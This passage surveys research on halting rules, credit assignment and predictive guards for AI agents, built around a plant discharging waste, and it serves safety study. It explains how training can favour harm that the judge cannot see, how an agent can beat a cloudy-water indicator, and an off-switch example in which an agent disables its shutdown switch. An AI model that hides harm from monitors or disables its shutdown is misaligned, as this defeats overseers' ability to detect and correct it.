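$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and $\omega$ sets the weight given to that difference. In theory, the optimal policy for this objective never has a higher intervention rate than $\pi_0$. In the experiment, the policy trained on this objective landed successfully. RIFT also consistently outperformed RLIF on a simulated running robot and a two-legged walker. The gains were largest when interventions were uninformative and the starting policy was good.

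The team also delayed the supervisor's reaction by a fixed number of steps. These are the shares of successful landings:

| Delay | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 62% | 99% |
| 8 steps | 27% | 100% |
| 20 steps | 35% | 99% |
| 32 steps | 1% | 99% |
| 64 steps | 2% | 99% |

RLIF's results vary a lot between training runs at delays of up to 20 steps, but its collapse at 32 steps is clear. RIFT's results are encouraging, but only for late interventions that still arrive within the episode. If an episode ended before the supervisor's reaction was due, the supervisor intervened on the last step, so the delay never caused a missed intervention. Harm that surfaces after the episode would be a different problem.

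RIFT also worked well when the supervisor missed violations at random. The agent landed successfully 95% of the time even when the supervisor failed to react to 99% of the steps that called for an intervention. Random misses weaken the penalty for every kind of violation equally, whereas a judge's blind spot removes it completely for one kind. In a small example from the same paper, the stopping rule used only horizontal criteria, and some RIFT agents crashed into the ground, which the rule didn't cover.

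False alarms did more damage because each one ends an episode and hides what would have happened next. When 99% of otherwise good episodes ended in a false alarm, RIFT's success rate fell to 61%, about the same as RLIF's.

RIFT's benefit comes from the information in its starting policy. RIFT brought no meaningful improvement when it started with a policy that had learned only from interventions and succeeded in nearly half of its landings. The supervisors in all these experiments were programs, so the results don't show how human supervisors with real reaction times would affect training.

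In another experiment, Pronovost and colleagues isolated the effect of termination. They set the explicit penalty for interventions to zero, so the agent should have kept its starting policy, but they let the software record each intervention as a termination. The agent still learned to avoid interventions, and its success at landing collapsed. Termination removed all later reward, and that loss outweighed the benefits of keeping the starting policy. They therefore record interventions as truncations with a penalty of 1. Anyone who uses termination to teach an agent to avoid halts should expect the same loss of task performance, which a falling number of halts would not reveal.

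### Why training can favour unseen harm

None of these experiments tested training on real harm that the judge misses, so the following is an inference from how returns work. Suppose the plant yields a reward of 1 per step. A policy that the judge halts at step 71 gets a return of 71, while a policy whose damage goes unseen gets 200. Training raises the probability of whatever gets a higher return, so it favours the second policy. This can happen even if the agent has no intent to hide anything and no representation of the judge.

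A careful policy that also ran for 200 steps would earn the same 200, so so far nothing favours harm over safety. That changes once waste brings reward. Suppose the plant earns 1 per unit discharged, each episode starts with a clean lake, and there is a second outlet into the bay, where nobody looks. Without discounting, the policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Does the judge halt it? | Reward without a penalty | Reward with a penalty of 300 per halt |
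|---|---|---|---|
| At most 100 units in total | No | 100 | 100 |
| 5 units per step towards the shore | Yes, at step 71 | 355 | 55 |
| 100 units by step 150, then 5 per step | No | 350 | 350 |
| 5 units per step into the bay | No | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Without a penalty, even the policy that the judge halts earns more than the careful one. A penalty above 255 reverses that order, but the careful policy still earns the least of the three that are not halted, and raising the penalty further does not change what those three earn. In practice, a large penalty may not eliminate even visible harm, as Saunders and colleagues found when they penalized catastrophes without blocking them.

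Early in training, an agent that has learned to discharge less towards the shore may well also discharge less into the bay, because neural networks tend to treat similar situations alike. But every unit discharged into the bay still brings reward and never a penalty, so further training works against this restraint. The pressure is weaker if the agent rarely tries discharging into the bay, or if harmful actions bring little extra reward.

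Similar pressure led the chatbot described earlier to exaggerate and the software installer to hide errors. Their reward came from a person's rating, whereas under a halting rule, continuing to run is enough of a reward.

### Sending the penalty back to its cause

Better credit assignment can at least direct the blame for visible harm to the right action. RUDDER, the method that Arjona-Medina and colleagues developed, does this in four steps:

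1. Collect complete episodes with their total rewards.
2. Train a neural network with a memory to predict the total from the sequence of states and actions so far.
3. At each step, compare the network's new prediction with its previous one.
4. Give the agent the difference as its reward for that step, with a correction at the end so that the total stays the same.

If $g_t$ is the prediction after step $t$, the new reward is $g_t - g_{t-1}$. Suppose the agent at the lake often stops at 100 units but sometimes continues. A well-trained network would lower its prediction sharply at the 21st discharge, so the agent would receive most of the penalty there instead of 50 steps later. Each episode's total reward stays the same, so a network that divides the reward badly only slows learning and doesn't change which policies are best.

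On the artificial task described earlier, RUDDER needed about 3,500 episodes at a delay of 10 steps and 3,900 at 35, so the delay hardly mattered. The gains on Atari games were smaller. RUDDER learned faster than the standard method in 32 of 52 games and had a higher final score in 29. It did considerably better in four games chosen for their long delays. However, its network works poorly on very long sequences and can create misleading rewards. For the Atari games, RUDDER processed episodes in chunks of 500 frames.

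*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several successors. One fits a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the observed total. Another reduces the computation this takes by using random parts of the episode. A third divides the total equally among all steps, which at the lake would assign the same blame to each of the 71 discharges.

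Harutyunyan and colleagues approach the problem from the outcome. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains the difference as one between foresight and hindsight: ordinary methods ask what an action will lead to, while theirs asks how likely the action was, given what later happened. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $h_k(a \mid s, s_k)$ the probability that it took that action, given that it reached state $s_k$ after $k$ steps. The value of an action is then exactly

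$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb E\left[\sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^k\, \frac{h_k(a \mid s, s_k)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\, r_k\right].$$

Suppose the agent opens a certain valve in 20% of all episodes, but in 60% of those that end with dead fish. The ratio is 3, so opening the valve makes dead fish three times as likely as on average. If the agent switches on a lamp as often in episodes that end with dead fish as in episodes overall, the ratio is 1. Only the difference from 1 counts when the agent compares actions, so it assigns no blame to switching on the lamp, even if the halt comes one step afterward.

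The team tested this on chains of states in which only the first decision matters and the agent cannot tell the intermediate states apart. The temporal-difference method failed because it relied on estimates for those states. The Monte Carlo method learned the task but did worse as the rewards became noisier. The state-based hindsight method was the most robust. However, the chains were only a few steps long. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies learning the hindsight probabilities from limited data as an open question, and *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) still discusses practical difficulties in estimating the ratio.

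### Comparing with a safe default

Sometimes the agent should get no blame for a halt. In the earlier example of two 60-step episodes, waste from the first caused a halt 11 steps into the second. In *Do No Harm*, Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) penalize an agent only for harm beyond what a default safe policy would have caused in the same situation. For a vehicle, that policy might be to brake as hard as possible.

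Let $W_\pi$ be the worst violation of a safety limit that follows if the agent continues with its own policy $\pi$, and $W_\mu$ the worst violation if the default policy $\mu$ takes over. A negative value means that the limit holds. Leaving out discounting and details of the estimation, the harm is

$$H = \mathbb E\big[\max\big(0,\; W_\pi - \max(0,\, W_\mu)\big)\big].$$

A simulator computes both outcomes under the same or similar random conditions, such as the same road friction. If a collision is already inevitable when the agent starts, the agent is responsible only for making the collision worse.

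At the lake, the natural default is to stop discharging. The first 60-step episode sends 300 units to the shore, which is 200 above the limit. The default would have sent none, so the harm is 200. If the second episode discharges nothing, its harm is zero, even though the judge halts it. Measuring harm against the default corrects the swapped labels, provided the simulation continues until all the waste has arrived.

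Vaskov and colleagues tested trained agents from 20,000 starting positions on each of two simulated tasks. Some of these positions were already beyond the default policy's ability to stay safe. The first two columns give success rates from starting positions where the default could stay safe, and the last two give the probability of harm:

| Training constraint | Success: rover | Success: parking a trailer | Harm: rover | Harm: parking a trailer |
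|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two existing methods | 93–95% | 89–90% | 6–9% | 18–20% |
| Limit on the amount of harm | 96% | 93% | 5% | 11% |
| Limit on the probability of harm | 99% | 93% | 2% | 17% |

Comparing with the default added 5% to training time for the rover and 25% for the trailer. The improvement is worthwhile, though neither version was best on both tasks. The method needs a default policy, a simulator and a measured safety limit. Braking is an obvious default for a vehicle, but for an agent managing a company's accounts, stopping halfway through a transfer may be worse than finishing it.

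### Harm that never enters the data

Suppose two episodes leave identical records of observations, actions and rewards, but fish died in the bay during only one of them. Any algorithm that learns only from these records makes the same update in both cases.

All three remedies fail because none can supply a penalty for harm that was never measured. RUDDER redistributes the total reward of an episode, so if that total contains no penalty for harm to the bay, there is none to assign to earlier actions. Hindsight credit assignment multiplies each reward by a measure of relevance, so a missing penalty stays at zero. Comparison with a default policy can show that the plant did more harm than stopping would have done, but only for the kinds of harm that the safety limit measures. If the limit covers only the shore, discharging into the bay counts as harmless under both policies.

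If an inspector finds dead fish in the bay after an episode has ended and somebody traces them to that episode, the operator can add a penalty to its record and train the agent on it again. RUDDER could then help find the discharge responsible, because it learns from complete episodes and doesn't need the penalty to arrive while the agent is running. A slow but reliable inspection is therefore useful for training even when it comes too late for a halt. This works only if someone finds the harm and the record includes the discharge that caused it.

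## Stopping on predicted harm instead of visible harm

An inspector who finds dead fish in the bay can improve the agent's next round of training. To prevent such deaths in the first place, a rule has to stop the plant before any damage occurs, so it has to act on a prediction. The prediction can come from simulating the future, from a sign that usually precedes the harm, or from a program that has learned how earlier runs went wrong.

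### Comparing the future with and without an action

A simulation can show what an action changes if it runs twice, once with the action and once with the agent doing nothing. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, used this comparison to discourage side effects that a designer had not thought to forbid. They gave the agent extra goals, by default 30 randomly generated ones, and penalized any action that changed how well it could still pursue them. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most discounted reward the agent can still collect for goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ mean doing nothing. Before scaling, the penalty is

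$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|.$$

A halting rule could use the same number and stop the agent before any action whose penalty is too high.

The paper's off-switch example shows how delay defeats this. An overseer will shut the agent down unless the agent disables the switch within its first two steps. The only extra goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent is running. With the paper's default discount factor, $\gamma = 0.996$, running forever gives a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma) = 250$.

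- If the agent disables the switch at step 1, the goal is worth 250.
- If it does nothing at step 1, the goal is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma) = 249$, because the calculation assumes that it will disable the switch at step 2.

The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1, although the real difference between running forever and shutting down is 250. To correct this, Turner and colleagues let both simulations continue with the agent idle and compare the values at the end. The agent is then still running in one simulation and off in the other, so the penalty is large. Their planning agents used a perfect model of the world to simulate as far as step 9. A version without a model, which could make only the one-step comparison, failed the off-switch test.

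Nine steps would not be enough at the lake, where a simulation, like a safety filter, has to cover the full 50-step delay.

Even a long simulation can miss delayed harm, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) showed in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. In their example, an agent has to leave a house to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. When the agent opens the door, the simulation predicts that the vase will break if the agent then does nothing. The agent therefore receives a penalty, whether or not it later closes the door. Once it is outside, the vase will break whether it walks away or does nothing, so comparing the two gives no penalty for walking away. A halting rule based on this comparison would either stop the agent from leaving at all or let it out and then let it walk away from the open door.

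Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing with a world where the agent has done nothing since the start of the episode. The vase is intact in that world, so the agent has a reason to close the door. But this baseline can also reward undoing useful work. An agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back afterwards. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, consider this problem unsolved, because each baseline encourages both helpful and harmful undoing, or neither.

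The baseline also determines whether small steps add up, as it did with Kagan's switches. If the simulation tracks waste, comparing against a single idle step shows one small discharge at a time, and comparing against an idle episode shows that episode's total. Only comparing against a lake where the plant has never run shows all the harm.

Doing nothing isn't always a safe standard, either. Lindner and colleagues point out that a car on a motorway will probably crash if its driver does nothing. A simulation in which the agent goes idle after one action also makes a jump look dangerous, because the agent never gets to land. In another of their examples, an agent runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a process that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. Someone still has to specify which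 of the predicted changes are bad.

### Early signs of a late outcome

Doctors often cannot wait years to learn whether a treatment saves lives, so they measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure. Statisticians call this a *surrogate endpoint*. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, gave a criterion for when it can replace the real outcome. Let $Z$ be the treatment, $S$ the early measure and $T$ the late outcome. The early measure must help to predict the outcome, and it must satisfy

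$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S).$$

Once we know the early measure, we learn nothing more about the outcome from knowing which treatment a patient received. The treatment's whole effect has to pass through the early measure.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows what can happen when it doesn't. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats. Many doctors therefore expected the drugs to save lives. The trial took patients whose extra beats had already responded to one of the drugs and randomly assigned them to continue with it or take a placebo. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, reported these deaths after an average of ten months:

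| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

If the criterion had held, patients with fewer extra beats should have died less often, whatever had reduced the beats. But the death rate on the drugs was 2.4 times the rate on placebo, so the drugs must have affected survival in a way that the count of extra beats did not reflect. A monitor that raised the alarm at frequent extra beats would have done so mostly in the placebo group, where fewer people died.

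At the lake, a good early indicator would be a gauge that measures the waste itself ten steps downstream of the outlet. At 5 units per step, a rule that halts the plant when 50 units have passed the gauge saves the fish, because it allows for the other 50 already on their way to the gauge. This works because all the waste that reaches the shore passes the gauge first.

A looser indicator may stop working once the agent learns from it. Suppose cloudy water near the outlet has always preceded dead fish, and the judge starts halting the plant when the water turns cloudy. The agent may learn to filter out the particles that cloud the water while still discharging the dissolved poison. Clear water is then no longer evidence that the fish will survive. To check the indicator again, someone has to track the new policy's effects until the late outcome is known, which is the wait the indicator was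 supposed to avoid.

### Guards that forecast an agent's next steps

The safety filters for cars and robots described earlier need a model of one particular machine. A guard built on a language model can instead draw on general knowledge about software, money and people. Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, give the example of an agent that sets up a graphics program that works only with an older driver, then plans to install a newer driver for a different task. The installation looks harmless, but it would break the graphics program. A guard can prevent this only if it connects the two tasks before the agent acts.

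They trained such a guard, called VANGUARD, in four steps:

1. Language models invent tasks and tools, play out an agent's run and make up the tools' replies. A reviewing model discards runs that do not show the intended risk.
2. The language model GPT-5.5 labels the run up to each key decision as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe, and summarizes what happens next. This produced 75,180 examples.
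3. The guard reads the run so far and writes eight forecasts of how it will continue. For each forecast, it gives eight verdicts on safety.
4. Each verdict earns a reward, mainly for matching the label. Each forecast earns half its reward for resembling the true continuation and half for the average reward of the verdicts based on it.

The last step favours forecasts that help the guard reach the right verdict. When Xiong and colleagues rewarded forecasts for resemblance alone, twice as many attacks succeeded. In use, the guard writes one forecast and one verdict before each action and stops the run only if the verdict is "unsafe".

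The team tested the guard on four benchmarks. These are the shares of attacks or unsafe runs that succeeded:

| Benchmark | What it tests | No guard | Best of six other guards | VANGUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads | 0.166 | 0.062 | 0.054 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | Risky tool use and broken safety rules | 0.293 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| AgentLAB | Attacks spread over many turns | 0.288 | 0.123 | 0.088 |
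| LPS-Bench | Plans whose danger appears later | 0.842 | 0.323 | 0.075 |
| Mean | | 0.397 | | 0.071 |

The agent also completed 68% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks, the same share as without a guard. The largest gain was on LPS-Bench, the benchmark closest to delayed harm.

To find out how much the forecasts contributed, the team repeated the tests on every benchmark except Agent-SafetyBench. The average attack success rate was 0.072 for the full guard and 0.149 for a version not trained to forecast. When the researchers supplied the true future, the rate was 0.052. Forecasting therefore halves the number of successful attacks, but perfect forecasts would prevent only slightly more than a quarter of the rest. The other failures occur because the guard misjudges the future even when it is given the correct one. The team trained each version only once, so the difference between 0.072 and 0.052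 may be partly due to chance.

The guard was much worse at predicting harm early in a run. Average attack success rose to 0.280 when the guard saw only the first quarter of each run, compared with 0.175 when it saw half and 0.121 when it saw three quarters. On LPS-Bench, about half of the attacks succeeded when the guard saw only the first quarter, and one of the ordinary guards did better. The guard apparently detects many dangers shortly before the harmful action, which is early enough if that action is also the commitment point.

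*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written forecast with a small neural network that keeps an updated numerical summary of the run. Before each action, the network predicts the next summary and calculates two scores, one for immediate danger and one for danger that is building up. A high immediate score blocks the action, and a high combined score puts it on hold. Lin and colleagues set both thresholds using safe runs, so that only a chosen share of those runs would trigger a false alarm.

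The training labels for gradual danger resemble the fear radius of Lipton and colleagues. They are highest just before the first hazardous action, shrink with each step further back, and are zero beyond a fixed distance. But they depend on the distance to the hazardous action rather than to the visible damage. A language model proposed which actions were hazardous, and two people checked its proposals. At the lake, labelling this way would require an annotator who already knew that the 21st discharge was the dangerous one.

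SafePred, by Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), instead asks a language model to predict the consequences of each action and uses the predicted risk to decide whether the agent may proceed. Lin and colleagues compared the two systems:

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs caught: DreamGuard | Unsafe runs caught: SafePred | False alarms: DreamGuard | False alarms: SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 37.0% | 3.7% | 44.4% |
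| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 33.5% | 29.4% | 5.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 37.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 14.7% | 9.8% | 30.8% |

DreamGuard took about 25 milliseconds per check, while SafePred took more than 10 seconds. On SafetyDrift, a benchmark where risks grow gradually, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, on average 3.6 steps ahead. On ASSE-Security, where most dangers are immediate, it did so in only 34.8% of unsafe runs.

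The SafetyDrift result is weaker evidence than it appears. DreamGuard learned from other runs in the same collection, and every detection and false-alarm rate reported for that benchmark is a multiple of 1/27. This suggests that the test set had only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs, so one mistake would change a rate by almost four percentage points. DreamGuard's developers also made the comparison themselves. The result is good evidence that a fast guard can work, but not that SafePred's approach is generally worse.

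Both new guards also learned from a narrow kind of harm. VANGUARD's training runs used simulated tools and labels written by a model, so it may have learned that model's blind spots. The benchmarks for both guards have outcomes known within the episode, which makes scoring possible but excludes harm that appears weeks later. The guards' memory is also limited. Xiong and colleagues cut the guard's record of the run to 6,000 characters, roughly a thousand words, so the record could easily omit the earlier driver setup. DreamGuard averages its risk scores in a way that gives old evidence less weight over time, which is a poor fit for waste that never decays.

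### Good prediction does not guarantee prevention

A guard can predict failure accurately and still make things worse by interrupting runs that would have gone well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, worked out when intervening helps. Let $p$ be the share of runs that fail without a guard, $r$ the share of those failures that the guard rescues, and $d$ the share of good runs that it spoils. The success rate then changes by

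$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d,$$

which is positive only if

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

A pilot with simulated household tasks estimated $r = 0.12$ and $d = 0.56$, which put the threshold failure rate at about 82%. The agent failed 89% of the tasks, so intervening should help. Out of 100 runs, the guard would rescue about 11 of the 89 failures and spoil about 6 of the 11 successes, a net gain of 4 to 5 runs. If the agent had failed only half the time, the guard would, at the same rates, have rescued 6 runs and spoiled 28.

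The guard was a small language model that predicted failure. Given one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, it ranked the step from the failing run as riskier about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning.

On questions that require combining several facts, no form of intervention improved any of the three agents tested, and one agent's success rate fell from 64% to between 35% and 39%. On a harder set of general assistant tasks, all three agents did worse with intervention. The only statistically significant gain was 2.8 percentage points, for one agent on household tasks. On the fact-combining questions, that agent succeeded 57% of the time without intervention, 51% with the guard, and 49% when interrupted equally often at random moments. Most of the damage therefore came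 from the interruption itself. Even perfect prediction would have raised success on these questions by only 4 to 8 percentage points.

Nearly all the spoiled runs followed an intervention in the first two steps. This makes delayed harm harder to handle, because the guard may have to intervene early to prevent it.

Vasudev and colleagues measured failed tasks, not harm, and their guard let the run continue. For a halting rule, we can extend the formula with the costs used earlier, $L$ for a missed harm and $K$ for a false halt that spoils a good run. Using the guard is then worthwhile if

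$$p > \frac{dK}{dK + rL}.$$

With the pilot's rates, a harm 99 times as bad as a spoiled run lowers the threshold from 82% to 4.5%. If the halt always comes after the commitment point and prevents nothing, $r$ is zero and the threshold is 100%, no matter how bad the harm is.

DreamGuard's results on AgentDojo can serve as an example, if we assume that every detection comes in time and every false alarm spoils a run. If a spoiled run is as bad as a harmful one, the guard is worthwhile only when more than 28% of runs would do harm. If 1% would, then in 10,000 runs the guard would correctly halt 77 and wrongly halt about 2,900. An operator might accept that for an agent that handles hospital records, but not for one that sorts email.

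### Letting the agent quit

The agent itself may notice that it doesn't know enough to continue. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested this with 12 language models in 144 scenarios, with another language model simulating the tools. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to an address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. The agent picks the first one if it has no instruction to quit, but stops and asks if it has detailed instructions.

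Merely telling the agents that they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them that they *must* quit if they could not rule out harm or lacked the information to act safely raised it by 0.40, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The instruction had very different effects on different models:

| Model | Share of tasks it quit | Safety before | Safety after |
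|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 | 1.87 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 | 2.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 | 0.41 |

This improvement comes with only a small loss of helpfulness, but the test favours quitting. All the scenarios have missing information and are designed to provoke mistakes, so the result is weak evidence of how much helpfulness would be lost on ordinary tasks. Another limitation is that a language model did the scoring.

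Quitting depends on the agent having some doubt at the right moment. An agent that discharges 0.4 units per step may never have any, because each step looks like the harmless one before it. But if the agent read the instruction strictly, it might refuse to make even the first discharge. Further training could also weaken the agent's tendency to quit. If the agent is rewarded for each step of operation, it loses as much reward by quitting as by being halted, so the designer would have to reward justified quitting separately.

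### Holding actions in a reversible stage

An operator can make an action reversible for long enough to see its effects, instead of trying to predict them more accurately. This is less strict than an edit automaton, which holds actions back completely until it has decided that they are acceptable. For example, a deleted file can stay in a recovery folder for 30 days, and a new version of a program can run for 1% of users first. The rollback in the experiments by Vasudev and colleagues and the hold in DreamGuard could both be part of such a system, but neither paper tested this approach against late harm.

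The stage has to last longer than the onset delay. If people notice a wrongly deleted file after ten days on average, and the delay is exponentially distributed, a 30-day recovery period saves $1 - e^{-3}$, or about 95%, of the files. A seven-day period saves about half. The operator also has to pay for storage. If the plant produces 5 units per step and each unit must wait 50 steps, the plant needs a tank for 250 units.

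Waiting helps only if the harm can show while the action is on hold. Waste in a closed tank harms nobody, however long it stays there, so the operator would have to put a few fish in the tank to see whether they survive. This test can reveal an unsuspected poison, but it would not account for the 99 units already in the lake from earlier episodes unless the operator reproduced the lake's total in the tank.

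In the incidents described earlier, a recovery folder outside the agent's control would have saved the family photographs, and separate backups would have saved the company's database. Neither would have helped with the 45,000 exported customer records, since nobody can recall data once it has left. A blanket preference for reversible actions doesn't solve this, because many tasks need some irreversible steps. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent making an omelette must break eggs, so a reward for keeping everything reversible doesn't distinguish a broken egg from a burning kitchen. The operator therefore has to decide which irreversible steps need approval.

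### Matching the measure to the harm

The three kinds of harm place different demands on each measure:

| Measure | Late harm | Cumulative harm | Unobserved harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated comparison with inaction | Yes, if the simulation covers the whole delay | Yes, if the baseline dates from before the first episode | Yes, if the model includes the affected place |
| Early indicator | Yes, if it still predicts the outcome under the current policy | Only if it tracks the total | Only if something visible reliably accompanies the harm |
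| Learned forecaster | For familiar harms within an episode | Only as far back as its memory reaches | Untested |
| Agent that quits | If the agent recognizes the risk | Poorly, because no single step raises doubt | Sometimes, because the agent knows its own actions |
| Reversible stage | Yes, if it outlasts the delay | Only with a total carried across episodes | Only if someone checks the right place |

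Unlike watching for damage, prediction can cover places without sensors. If a simulation includes the current that carries waste into the bay, a rule can stop the plant before the fish there die, even though the judge sees only the shore. But if the simulation has the current wrong, nobody will find out unless someone checks the bay, so the operator still needs random audits there to test the predictions.
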